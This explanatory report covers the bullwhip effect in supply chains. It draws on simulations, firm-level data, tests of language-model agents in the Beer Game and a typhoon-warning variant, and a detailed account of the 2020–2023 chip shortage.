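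Anderson and colleagues built a simple simulation of one machine maker and one customer. When they fed in American manufacturing output from 1960 to 1992, the simulation produced swings of about the right size and timing, even though they hadn't tuned it to fit. They then raised demand for the customer's product by 8%. The amplification caused by stocks of goods was only about a quarter as large as that caused by machine purchases. A planner that removed every error in inventory management would therefore leave most of this industry's swings in place.

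Other experiments with the simulation tested which firm could do something about it:

- When the customer based its forecasts on 36 months of demand instead of 18, orders for machines became much steadier.
- When the machine maker did the same, neither orders nor shipments changed. It did keep more of its experienced workers.
- When the machine maker halved its production lead time from 18 months to 9, its backlog halved, but the customer's capacity became more volatile, because the backlog had been smoothing deliveries.

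Shorter lead times reduce the swings that come from forecasting stocks, but a long queue for machines also absorbs shocks, and a planner that clears the queue passes more of each boom on to the customer. American machine-tool builders once relied on long backlogs to carry them through slumps, but in the 1970s and 1980s, foreign rivals that delivered faster took much of their market.

Anderson and colleagues also report from their fieldwork that most of the long production time in this industry went to coordination and to the engineering needed to adapt each machine to the customer's product, and much less went to building the machine. This supports the view that planning could remove most of the delay, at least for a single order in a plant that isn't overloaded.

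Slumps do lasting damage because firms lose experienced workers. With large swings in demand, the simulated machine maker kept laying off experienced people and hiring new ones, so it needed 11.8 workers on average to do what 10 could do in steady conditions. The share of novices rose from 33% to 47%. One machine-tool firm that the researchers visited considered an operator fully competent only after five years of training. Automation might help more than planning, since a robot's skills are stored as software and would not be lost in a slump.

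### What the records of real firms show

Most early evidence for the bullwhip effect came from case studies, and people write case studies about firms with a problem. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) used data on whole American industries and found less amplification than the textbooks suggest. Of 75 industries, 61 amplified swings in demand when seasonal patterns were removed from the data, but only 39 did when they were left in. Retail industries generally did not amplify them.

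The difference comes from Christmas and other predictable peaks. Firms build up stock before these peaks, so their orders vary less over the seasons than their sales do. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, found the same in 26 of 31 industries. This is probably the best evidence that foresight works, because these swings in demand are large and predictable, and they mostly shrink as they pass upstream.

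Bray and Mendelson studied more than 4,000 companies between 1974 and 2008. In about two thirds of them, orders varied more than sales. The variance of orders exceeded that of sales by 15.8% on average, though the median was only 6.7%. They also showed why the effect had looked so weak in industry data. One firm's surge often coincides with another's lull, so unexpected swings cancel out when researchers add firms together, while seasonal patterns do not. The average fell from 15.8% for single firms to slightly below zero for broad industry groups.

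The industries that fast growth would need most are among the worst.

| Type of firm | Extra variance in orders, % of demand variance |
|---|---|
| Retail, average | −3 |
| Mining, oil and gas, average | 10 |
| Wholesale, average | 18 |
| Manufacturing, average | 20 |
| Industrial machinery | 28 |
| Electronic equipment | 29 |
| Primary metals | 30 |

They also split the amplification by how far ahead a firm could have forecast the change in demand. Changes with less than three months' notice accounted for 51% of it, and changes with more than nine months' notice accounted for 30%. The 51% is hard to fix because suppliers have little time to react, whatever information they get. Better planning could probably reduce the 30%, since firms could have seen those changes coming and still passed them on enlarged.

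Researchers disagree about whether information technology has already reduced this amplification. Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification was a third lower after 1995 than before. They chose that year because computing prices began to fall much faster around then. But Seifert and Isaksson, in *The bullwhip effect in supply chains and how to prevent it*, found no significant decline between 1976 and 2009. In their roughly 15,000 observations of buyers and their suppliers, the supplier's demand was 90% more variable than the buyer's.

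Bray and Mendelson compare each firm's production with its own sales, so their measure would pick up a firm's improvements in managing its stock. Seifert and Isaksson compare one firm's demand with the next firm's, which also picks up problems between the two. Computers may have improved planning inside companies more than cooperation between them, which would fit both results, but differences in the samples could also explain the gap. At best, three decades of better software reduced the amplification by a third.

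All these figures are rough. Fransoo and Udenio point out that researchers usually have to use sales in place of demand and estimate production from changes in inventory, and that combining many products hides part of the effect. A bigger limitation for the growth question is that production and sales figures reflect how firms manage their goods, not how they buy their machines, so they leave out most of the accelerator effect.

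After a large shock, the swings can last for years. World chip sales rose by more than 35% between 1998 and 2000, then fell by almost as much by 2002. *Not with a bang, but with a whimper* (Bezemer and Akkermans, 2003) reports that inventories at one large European chipmaker took two years to return to normal. Its simulation suggested that the firm would have coped better with faster expansion, larger buffer stocks and a lower utilisation target. The lower utilisation target is another reason to doubt Binder's fastest growth rates.

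### What a planner could remove

Each cause has known remedies, many of which firms were already using in the 1990s.

| Cause | What better planning could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Batched orders | Order little and often, share trucks, spread customers over the week | Steps that only make sense in large lots, such as a shipload of ore |
| Price changes | Keep prices steady or fix them by contract | Sellers who want promotions |
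| Updated forecasts | Share sales data, forecast once for the whole chain, shorten queues | Real surprises, multiplied by the remaining lead time |
| Shortage gaming | Prove that supply is adequate, check what buyers need | Competition for goods that really are scarce |
| Accelerator effect | Spread purchases over more years | The extra machines themselves |

Batching is the easiest cause of the swings for AI to remove, because software that places and checks orders at almost no cost removes the reason to save them up. Forecasting is the next most promising one to tackle. A single planner could forecast and order for a whole chain, as Procter & Gamble did when it managed the supply of nappies to Walmart. The obstacle is getting the data. Fransoo and Udenio note that shops would have to share their sales figures to benefit manufacturers, even though shops suffer least from the swings and many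 regard those figures as a competitive secret.

Information does much to prevent shortage gaming when there is no real shortage. A buyer that can see its supplier's stock and production schedule then has no reason to exaggerate its orders. One manufacturer in Seifert and Isaksson's research compared each order with the customer's past sales and with consumption further downstream, refused excessive orders, and ended up with a larger market share.

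But when goods really are short, Lee and colleagues concede that sharing information won't satisfy everyone, because even honest orders exceed supply. They suggest rationing by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that a larger order no longer earns a larger share. That works in a stable market. In a fast-changing economy, it would send transformers to companies that bought them five years ago, and a new robot factory with no purchase history would get none. Charging more, or making buyers pay for what they reserve, avoids that problem but puts buyers who need the goods and are short of cash at a disadvantage.

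### Why the transition is worse than fast growth

Fast growth doesn't by itself make orders swing more than demand. Chen and colleagues find that when demand rises along a straight line, having to estimate the trend adds to the amplification, but the steepness of the line does not. By the same reasoning, an economy that reliably doubled every year would have steadier orders than a slow-growing one in which nobody was sure of next year's growth.

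The accelerator effect also weakens when growth is fast. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year and the stock grows at a rate *g*, yearly orders equal (0.1 + *g*) times the stock. At 3% growth, orders are 13% of the stock, and a slowdown of one percentage point cuts them by about 8%. At 70% growth, orders are 80% of the stock, and the same slowdown cuts them by just over 1%. Most machine purchases are then for expansion, which is continuous.

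The trouble comes in moving from 3% growth to 70%, because yearly orders for machines have to rise from 13% of the stock to 80%, about a sixfold increase, before the stock has grown. Perfect information would not reduce this increase, because it is not distortion. The machine makers would have to meet it largely by expanding their own plants.

Machine makers would also have to believe that the growth in demand is real. The early stage of the transition would look much like the false booms of the past, with orders several times higher than normal, customers complaining of shortages and many ordering from several suppliers at once. Some of the extra orders would be false, because a real shortage leads customers to order more than they need. A planner that could separate real orders from duplicates would be most valuable at this stage, since the makers' decision to expand limits how fast everyone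 else can expand.

Even a machine maker that trusted its orders would have to consider how the boom might end. If the stock of machines stopped growing, orders would drop from 80% of the stock to 10%, and a maker that had kept up with demand would have eight times the capacity it needed.

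## What happened when AI agents ran simulated supply chains

Telling real orders from duplicates takes judgement, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents have enough to run even a simple supply chain. In these tests, an agent is a language model that reads a description of a firm's stock and orders and replies with how much to order next. Most of the tests use the Beer Game.

In the game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, the wholesaler from the distributor, and the distributor from the factory, which brews the beer. Players see only their own stock, their unfilled orders and what the tier below has just ordered. Once a week they decide how much to order. The order takes a week or two to reach the next tier, and the beer takes about two weeks to arrive. Each week,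 a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1. In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on, but nobody warns the players of the increase.

John Sterman of MIT published the classic experiment in 1989. His teams spent about ten times as much as his benchmark, a simple ordering rule that used only what the players could see. He also estimated the rule that best described the players' own orders. On average, they made up about a quarter of any gap in their stock each week and counted only about a third of the beer they had on order. Joo, Cheon and Lee reuse these estimates in their 2026 paper on large language model (LLM) agents, *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*.

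Suppose a player is 10 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. A player who tries to close the whole gap each week and ignores the beer already on order will order 10 extra cases four times before the first arrive, or 40 in all. Counting a third of the beer on order cuts the total to about 24, still more than twice the need. The player one tier up mistakes these extra orders for real demand and over-orders too.

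A supply chain can do well in this game by simply matching orders to demand. Suppose every tier starts with 12 cases, waits three weeks for deliveries and always orders exactly what its customer ordered. For three weeks after demand jumps, each tier ships 4 more cases a week than it receives, which uses up its 12 cases just as the larger deliveries begin. No customer waits, and the whole chain spends about $156. The rule works because the starting stock happens to cover the three-week delay. With a four-week delivery time, every tier would fall short and stay short.

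### Language models against students

The most detailed test with AI agents, from 2026, assigned the four positions to four copies of the same language model. The human benchmark came from 12 teams at Georgia Tech, totaling more than 100 students. The researchers excluded one team whose costs reached $208,920. The other 11 teams spent an average of $3,207 over 20 weeks.

| Player | Cost without help | Cost with the best set-up tested |
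|---|---|---|
| Student teams, average | $3,207 | |
| Student teams, median | $1,735 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $2,171 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| A small Qwen model | $728 | $652 |

In the headline result, AI agents had a cost of $652, 80% below the human teams' $3,207. Newer models also did much better than their predecessors. Simulated costs were 70% lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, and 82% lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with Llama 3.3.

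However, a few teams that did very badly raised the students' average spending. The median team spent $1,735. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick both spent more than that until they had help, and even then GPT-5 mini spent only 8% less than the median team. The best student team spent $695.50, less than the Qwen model did on its own. The researchers describe exceeding human experts, but the students were not professional planners.

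The best result came from a model small enough to run on a laptop, listed as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's main text and Qwen2.5 3B in its detailed table. It may have outperformed more capable models because it reacted less to the information it received, which helps in this game.

The agents had two kinds of help, a coordinating agent that told every tier what customers were buying that week and a limit on spending. Sharing the current week's demand cut costs by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Telling agents about stock and deliveries elsewhere in the chain often made the swings bigger.

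### Why the same agents gave different results

The researchers also ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, changing nothing between runs. GPT-5 mini spent $3,927 on average but $8,644 in its worst run. Llama 4 Maverick averaged $4,026 and spent $8,912 in its worst run. A firm would find it hard to rely on a planner whose costs might double for no visible reason.

The researchers call the cause *agent bullwhip*. Small random differences between an agent's decisions grow as they pass upstream, just as swings in demand do. In any given week, the retailer's orders barely varied from run to run, but the distributor's and the factory's varied a lot, and the differences widened as the game went on. The same thing happened when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused it.

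A simple model explains the growth. Suppose each agent sets a target for its stock and gets it slightly wrong at random, with variance σ². If the target is too high one week, the agent orders too much and then orders less the next week to correct it. The error therefore enters its orders twice and adds a variance of 2σ². The next tier takes these swings for changes in demand and multiplies their variance by at least

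Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ),

where θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, usually the lead time plus one, and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. Each tier also adds errors of its own, so the variance of orders at tier *k* is at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(*k*−1)).

The table gives this minimum for the fourth tier.

| Lead time | Weight on the latest order | Γ | Variance at the fourth tier |
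|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.20 | 3.3 | 103σ² |
| 3 weeks | 0.05 | 1.4 | 15σ² |
| 1 week | 0.20 | 2.0 | 29σ² |
| 1 week | 0.05 | 1.2 | 11σ² |

Shorter lead times and steadier forecasts help here, as they do with ordinary demand swings. But even with constant forecasts, the errors of four agents would add up to 8σ², so the only complete fix is for the agents to make fewer errors.

Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer is a standard way to reduce random errors. The researchers tried this with 10 answers per decision and then with 100, and the runs still differed as much as before. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering rule, so more answers repeat the same mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or overlooking deliveries already on the way.

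### Spending limits and training

The spending limit capped agents' orders at twice total customer demand. In the 20-week games, it cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for the Qwen model, which rarely placed panic orders. In the 25-week game, it cut the Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its worst-case cost by 45%.

A cap like this works because someone already knows roughly what demand will be. A cap at twice normal demand would block most of the sixfold rise in machine orders that a fast transition needs. A higher cap would allow more growth but also more panic ordering.

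The researchers also trained the Qwen model on the game itself. The model played groups of games with random demand, and training strengthened the decisions that led to lower costs than the group's average. One copy of the model learned from all four positions, but during play each agent still saw only its own tier.

| Qwen model, 25-week game | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Spread, as a share of the average |
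|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Adding the limit to the trained model brought only a little further improvement. This is good evidence that most of the instability comes from a lack of practice. Practice is easy to supply in a game, but a real firm would need a simulator that behaves like its own supply chain. The model's training also included plenty of random demand but no shortages, wars or new products.

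Training four separate models, each on its own tier's costs, did worse than no training. Separate firms in real supply chains would naturally train their agents that way. The successful training also scored each decision by the costs of the tier that made it, so the gain seems to come from one model learning all four positions, not from scoring decisions by the whole chain's costs. Firms that bought their ordering agent from the same supplier might get this benefit without merging or sharing their financial records, though this experiment didn't test that.

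### Experiments that found less

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, and all of them amplified the swings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best on a one-off ordering problem, in which a shop chooses its stock for a single selling season, and worst in the Beer Game. Doing well at a single decision therefore does not guarantee doing well at a chain of them. Sharing information cut one measure of amplification for Qwen-2.5-72B from 13.8 to 4.5. It also made the swings almost vanish for GPT-4o, but only because the model copied its partners' orders.

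Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, studied what happens when some firms have better planners than others. They ran each version of the game 32 times. Demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases, and the agents knew this range. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were the weaker planners, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 were the stronger.

Even teams of only stronger models amplified swings in demand, and all the models gave too little weight to goods on order. Still, their orders were steadier than people's. Without shared information, the median variance of orders was about 12 to 14 for the stronger models and 20 to 31 for two groups of human players, compared with 6.7 for customer demand. The gap in average variance was far larger, with about 30 for the models and more than 1,000 for people, because some human teams lost control completely.

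More surprisingly, when Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model to the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer alone, that firm's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. They argue that a more capable planner with a narrow view reacts more strongly to misleading orders. The instruction to each agent to minimise its own costs may also have contributed. Total cost was lowest when all four firms had the stronger model and could see one another's stock and unfilled orders.

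If real firms adopt AI planners at different speeds, the early adopters could make things harder for the others. Competitors are unlikely to share all their information, but they may not need to. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues let only some of the firms share information. An abstract with the same title reports that partial sharing can bring benefits comparable to full transparency.

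The agents' instructions also matter a great deal. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave agents different attitudes to risk. The variance of the manufacturer's orders was 109 times that of demand with risk-neutral agents, and about 54,000 times with agents told to avoid shortages above all. Letting each firm see its supplier's stock, backlog and lead times cut these figures to 6 and 378. But among agents that accepted more risk, the same information made the retailer's and wholesaler's orders less steady. Telling an agent never to run out of parts may therefore cause more trouble than choosing a weaker model.

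*MANGO Arena* (Amar, November 2026) reports a small pilot with three current but small models. It adapts a classroom factory game in which firms can't spend cash they don't have and lose any sale they can't fill at once. When the models placed the orders, the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand, and the supplier's was 13 to 179 times. Under a textbook rule that orders just enough to bring stock plus goods on order back to a target, the ratios were 6 to 7 for the retailer and 41 to 120 for the supplier.

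Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game has no fixed cost of ordering that would justify combining orders. The agents shared their stock levels and forecasts on a public message board, but this did not stop the swings. Customers were little affected, since the chains filled at least 94% of their orders in every game.

Amar then replayed games with the same model and the same demand. In one game, the factory's amplification went from 6.9 to 113, and in another, the supplier's went from 8 to 134. Failed calls to a model had also entered the first results as orders of zero. The pilot had only three demand sequences per condition, so it can't rank the models or show how they respond to a fire at a supplier, which was one of its aims. It does confirm the run-to-run instability in a different game with newer models.

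### The newest models and a false alarm

Joo and colleagues tested four models that were current in November 2026, some larger than Amar's. Demand again varied between 0 and 8 units, this time daily. The agents knew this range, saw how much they had on order and aimed to minimise the whole chain's total cost. Under these favourable conditions, and in normal weather, no model's orders swung more than demand at any tier.

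| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Share of goods on order counted | Change in expected cost from a typhoon warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule | 593 | all | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 69% to 90% | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 47% to 80% | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 52% to 84% | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 27% or less | +169 |
| Rule fitted to human players | 1,284 | 34% | −6 |

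All four models incurred lower costs than the human-like rule, by 18% to 52%, and higher costs than the textbook rule, by 4% to 77%. The textbook rule is a one-line formula, but its targets were tuned in advance to this exact game, while the models had no practice and ran with low reasoning effort.

A language model should have an advantage when information comes in words, so Joo and colleagues added a port between the factory and the importer (the distributor's place in the chain) and a typhoon that might close it. On day 11, a warning put the chance of closure at 50%. On day 15, an update raised it to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Any closure lasted from day 17 to day 19. Orders took four days to arrive, so only extra orders placed on days 11 and 12 could arrive before a closure.

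The best response tested was for the importer to add half of its expected loss to its stock target while everyone else did nothing. Three of the four models ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a rule that covers the whole expected loss. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly, and this drew stock away from the importer that needed it. The warning raised average costs for every model, though with only 10 demand sequences the increase is clear only for Opus and Sonnet. Even when the port did close, no model benefited on average from the warning.

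This is a form of shortage gaming, except that no shortage had happened yet and no customer was competing for supply. If AI agents across an economy read the same news and place orders within minutes, a credible rumour of a coming transformer shortage might fill order books faster than any human panic has. A spending cap could prevent this, as could better training if it included false alarms.

| Test | Models | Age of the models | Did orders swing more than demand? |
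|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-2.5-72B | 2024 to mid-2025 | Yes, for all five |
| Jiang and colleagues, mixed ability | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Yes |
| Comparison with students | Mainly GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, a small Qwen | 2024 to 2025 | Yes, until trained |
| Amar | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, GPT-6 Luna | current in late 2026 | Yes |
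| Joo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol | current in late 2026 | Not in normal weather |

Newer models seem to order better, but the trend is hard to measure because the rules and instructions differ so much between tests. Amar's and Joo's models are of similar age but gave opposite results, most likely because Joo's were more capable, were given the range of demand and worked towards a common goal.

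### What the Beer Game leaves out

The delivery time is fixed in every one of these games, so good and bad teams wait equally long for their beer when the supplier has stock. Good play reduces the extra wait caused by shortages upstream and avoids spending money on beer that nobody wants yet. Players can't make beer brew faster, build a second brewery, qualify a new bottle supplier or redesign the product.

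Capacity limits also play little part in these simulations. In Joo's game the factory can make any amount, so a large order may arrive late but can always be filled, and an overload like the one in transformer manufacturing cannot arise. Success in the Beer Game therefore means steadier orders and less idle stock, not faster growth.

The typhoon experiment comes closest to a real bottleneck, because the port could handle only 5 units a day after reopening while 4 new ones kept arriving. The 12 units that piled up during a three-day closure took 12 more days to clear. The chance of a closure raised the textbook chain's expected cost by 57.7, averaged over 1,000 demand sequences, and the best use of the warning saved 6.3, about a ninth of that. Most of the loss came from the port's limited capacity. Ordering well a few days ahead could do little about that, and players could not add a second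 berth, which would have helped more.

### Ordering software in real shops

Large retailers have moved beyond simulations and let machine-learning systems place real orders. The Chinese online retailer JD.com ran a field experiment with a system by Meng Qi and colleagues that learned order sizes directly from past data, instead of forecasting demand and then applying a formula. Compared with the company's existing practice, the system substantially cut both the cost of holding stock and the cost of running out. Cutting both is strong evidence of better planning, because a retailer can always reduce one by accepting more of the other.

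When Alibaba compared an ordering algorithm with its human buyers, the algorithm also left fewer shelves empty while holding less stock. During China's pandemic lockdowns, the buyers over-ordered in panic, and the algorithm did so less. The language models did the opposite before the typhoon. Training may explain the difference, because Alibaba's algorithm had learned from its own suppliers' records how deliveries change, while the language models had only a prompt.

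These trials are better evidence than any game, but they come from retail. Retail has the least amplification to remove, and it sells thousands of standard products with daily sales figures to learn from. The machinery and metals firms whose orders swing most sell far fewer units, often built to each customer's design, so a learning system has very little sales history.

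## What the chip shortage of 2020–2023 shows

Chipmakers sell standard parts in huge numbers, so they have far more sales history to plan with than machinery makers do. This did not protect them or their customers. Between 2020 and 2022 the average wait for a chip doubled, and car plants stopped for lack of parts that can cost a few cents. By 2023 some chipmakers had more chips than they could sell. This is the best-documented recent shortage, and better planning would help with some of its causes much more than others.

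### How the shortage unfolded

World car sales fell by more than a third in March and April 2020, as the pandemic spread. Carmakers, which kept little stock, cancelled chip orders. People now working from home were buying laptops and tablets, and chip factories filled up with orders for those devices. When carmakers ordered again, the factories had little capacity left. According to TIME, the carmakers blamed the chip manufacturer TSMC, whose chairman, Mark Liu, replied, "You are my customer's customer's customer." Chip companies and parts makers stand between TSMC and a car plant, so TSMC could not directly see what the plant needed.

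Trade politics then pushed orders up further. In March 2021, Liu said that tension between the United States and China had led some companies to double their orders, according to Caixin's *U.S.-China Tensions Worsen Chip Crunch, TSMC Chairman Says* (2021). Others were rushing to take the market that sanctions had closed to the Chinese company Huawei. Three months later, Willy Shih of Harvard Business School said in Marketplace's *What the beer game can teach about supply chain challenges* (2021) that notebook makers were reacting to the shortage by ordering more chips.

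The investment firm Susquehanna Financial Group tracks the average lead time for chips. fDi Intelligence and the trade site SemiMedia both report its figures.

| Month | Average lead time |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | 13.6 weeks |
| December 2021 | 25.8 weeks |
| May 2022 (peak) | 27.1 weeks |
| October 2022 | 25.5 weeks |
| February 2023 | about 23 weeks |

Some chips had much longer lead times. Microcontrollers, the small processors that run single functions in cars and appliances, had a lead time of 35.7 weeks in February 2022, according to SemiMedia (2022).

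Waits grew partly because stocks ran out. Infineon, a German chipmaker that supplies carmakers, assumes in one of its models that making a chip takes 20 weeks. That is longer than the average wait in May 2020, presumably because many chips came from distributors' stock. Once that stock was gone, buyers had to wait in the queue and then for the full production time.

Estimates of lost car production in 2021 vary widely. TIME reported 3.9 million fewer cars than in 2020. Urbańczyk's *The Amplification of the Bullwhip Effect in the Electronics Industry* (2022) gives 7.7 million. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which uses the shortage as evidence that chip capacity takes years to expand, gives about 11 million. The consultancy AlixPartners put the industry's loss at $210 billion (The National, 2022). That works out to about $27,000 a car if 7.7 million were lost, which is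 a believable price, but only $19,000 if 11 million were.

By Urbańczyk's figures, the average car in 2021 contained $450 worth of chips, so all the chips for 7.7 million cars would have cost about $3.5 billion. That is a sixtieth of the lost revenue and 0.8% of the $440 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2020. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) explains why economists' usual models miss losses like this. Stocks run out quickly, new supply can take months or years, and a car that lacks one chip is unfinished. In the models, the price of a scarce chip rises until somebody makes more of it, and the higher price barely changes the price of a car.

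### What the Commerce Department found

In September 2021 the American government asked chipmakers and their customers for data on stocks, demand and deliveries. More than 150 firms replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), published the following January, found that buyers' median stock of chips fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

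The number is correct, but it covers only the chips that buyers found hardest to get, and it comes from just 25 chip users, according to Knight in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. The department also found that median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, but again only for the chips that buyers had singled out. Its press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, omits these limits and applies both figures to chips in general.

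The department also reported, using data from the Semiconductor Industry Association, that chip factories ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. At that level a factory can produce little more, because its equipment also needs regular maintenance.

Most of the scarce chips were old designs. The survey found shortages of microcontrollers made with 40- to 250-nanometre processes, analogue chips made with processes as old as 800 nanometres, and optical chips for sensors and switches. TSMC was then selling 5-nanometre chips. Respondents named factory capacity as the main bottleneck. The department was then asking Congress for $52 billion to expand American chipmaking, and chipmakers stood to benefit, so both had a reason to stress a lack of factories over poor ordering. But the utilisation figures suggest the factories really were full.

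Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the survey showed no evidence of hoarding, but the survey was badly suited to detecting it. Buyers reported their stocks of the chips they were short of, whereas a hoarder would have large stocks of other chips. The survey was also voluntary, and Raimondo said a few firms had not supplied what the department needed, according to amNY's *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some pricing*.

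### Whether buyers hoarded

Liu told TIME that more chips were going into factories than were leaving them in finished products, so people had to be accumulating chips somewhere in the supply chain. Urbańczyk looked for these stocks in the 2019 and 2021 accounts of 12 electronics makers listed on the Warsaw stock exchange. The value of their materials doubled between those years, and their stocks of materials rose from 35 days to 60, although a shortage would be expected to reduce these stocks. Higher component prices explain only part of the increase in value, since one of the firms put the average price rise at about 10%.

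Urbańczyk then interviewed managers at three of these firms and at one chipmaker. Two of the three electronics makers admitted to a little panic buying, and the third denied any. Urbańczyk had expected panic to explain the growth in stocks but concluded that it was only one of several causes. One firm had kept orders it no longer needed because it would have lost its place in the queue by cancelling them. Forecasts were also much worse when firms had to order a year or more ahead.

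The chipmaker gave a reason other than hoarding for full storerooms. If a device needs 200 parts and one is missing, the other 199 pile up. This reconciles the two sets of figures, because a factory can hold 60 days of materials and still have less than five days' supply of a chip it needs. High stocks therefore don't prove hoarding.

The sample is small and comes from one country. All three firms had stocks that had grown and managers who were willing to talk, so the interviews can't show how common panic was.

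The three firms described how they coped. At one, engineers spent 80% of their time testing substitutes for missing components. Some firms paid brokers five to ten times the normal price for parts that are usually cheap. Staff at two firms used spreadsheets to work out what to order, in one case because the planning software could show the need for the original component but not for its replacement. None of the three had to stop production entirely. AI could probably make finding and checking substitutes much faster, and substitutes let firms ship more products without new chip factories.

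### Why orders grew without any panic

As with transformers, a longer lead time raises orders by itself, because buyers have to keep more on order. The average wait for chips grew by 13.5 weeks over the two years to May 2022, so buyers who raised their outstanding orders to match would have ordered about 13% more than they used during that period. As lead times fell by four weeks over the next nine months, they would have ordered about 10% less than they used. Orders would therefore have dropped by a fifth even if consumption had stayed constant and nobody had panicked or double-booked. A chipmaker that knew its customers' chip use as well as their orders could subtract this effect.

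Jaenichen, Liepold and colleagues, most of whom worked at Infineon, tried to reproduce the car industry's part of the shortage in *Simulating and Evaluating Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021). Their simulated supply chain has a silicon supplier, a chipmaker, two tiers of parts makers and a carmaker. They fed in actual world car sales, assumed that the electronics in each car grew by 4% a year, and adjusted the firms' ordering habits until the simulated chip orders matched those a real chipmaker had received.

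In the simulation, car sales fell by more than a third and chip orders fell at least twice as far. About a year after the slump began, car sales were still below their old level, while chip orders were around 40% above theirs. Factories could not expand in time or add shifts, because chip lines already run day and night. Ulrich (2022), in *Challenges for Achieving Supply Chain Resilience and Transparency within CoyPu*, an Infineon presentation, shows the same 40% increase and adds that the model cannot include double bookings, so real orders may have risen further.

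Jaenichen and colleagues then changed how the firms behaved. Making the chipmaker hold 5% or 10% more stock reduced the shortage a little. Doubling the time over which the carmaker and both tiers of parts makers adjusted their forecasts eliminated the shortage at one tier of parts makers and cut it by more than half at the other.

This is the closest thing to an estimate of what calmer ordering could have saved, and it is probably too high for the shortage as a whole. The simulated shortage ends in the second quarter of 2021, but real lead times kept rising for another year. The model covers only the car industry, so it leaves out the laptop and phone makers that were competing for the same factories. It also treats all chips as one product. Its good match with the chipmaker's orders is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the model was tuned to produce that match.

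#### A stock rule that made things worse

Some of the swings came from software that was working as intended. Many carmakers' suppliers set their stock targets in weeks of supply, and computers reorder automatically to meet them. *The Bullwhip Effect in End-to-End Supply Chains* (Ehm, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens to such a target when demand jumps. The table below extends the paper's example to a warehouse that aims for three weeks' supply and receives deliveries immediately.

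| Week | Demand | Stock left | Target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| Slump, week 1 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| Slump, week 2 | 100 | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Slump, week 3 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Slump, week 4 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Recovery, week 1 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 500 |
| Recovery, week 2 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 200 |

Demand halves and orders stop for three weeks. Demand then doubles and orders rise fivefold.

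Ehm and colleagues, who also work at Infineon, simulated this rule for a chipmaker whose production takes 20 weeks. Demand fell from 100 units a week to 50 and later jumped to 150. Under the weeks-of-supply rule, the signal to the chip factory dropped to zero for about seven weeks, and the chips that the car industry had stopped taking went to other customers. With a fixed stock target, the signal fell only to 50. When demand came back, the warehouse with the fixed target ran down later and had a smaller backlog, but there was still a shortage.

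The demand pattern is invented, and the simulation leaves out both over-ordering and the shift of factory capacity to electronics. It also assumes that demand recovers. If demand had stayed at 50, the fixed target would have left the warehouse with twice as many weeks of stock as intended. The slower forecasts in the other Infineon simulation have the same weakness. Both remedies reduce the reaction to a slump, which was the right response in 2020 because car sales recovered, but a planner would have had to foresee that recovery in April 2020, when most of the world was in lockdown.

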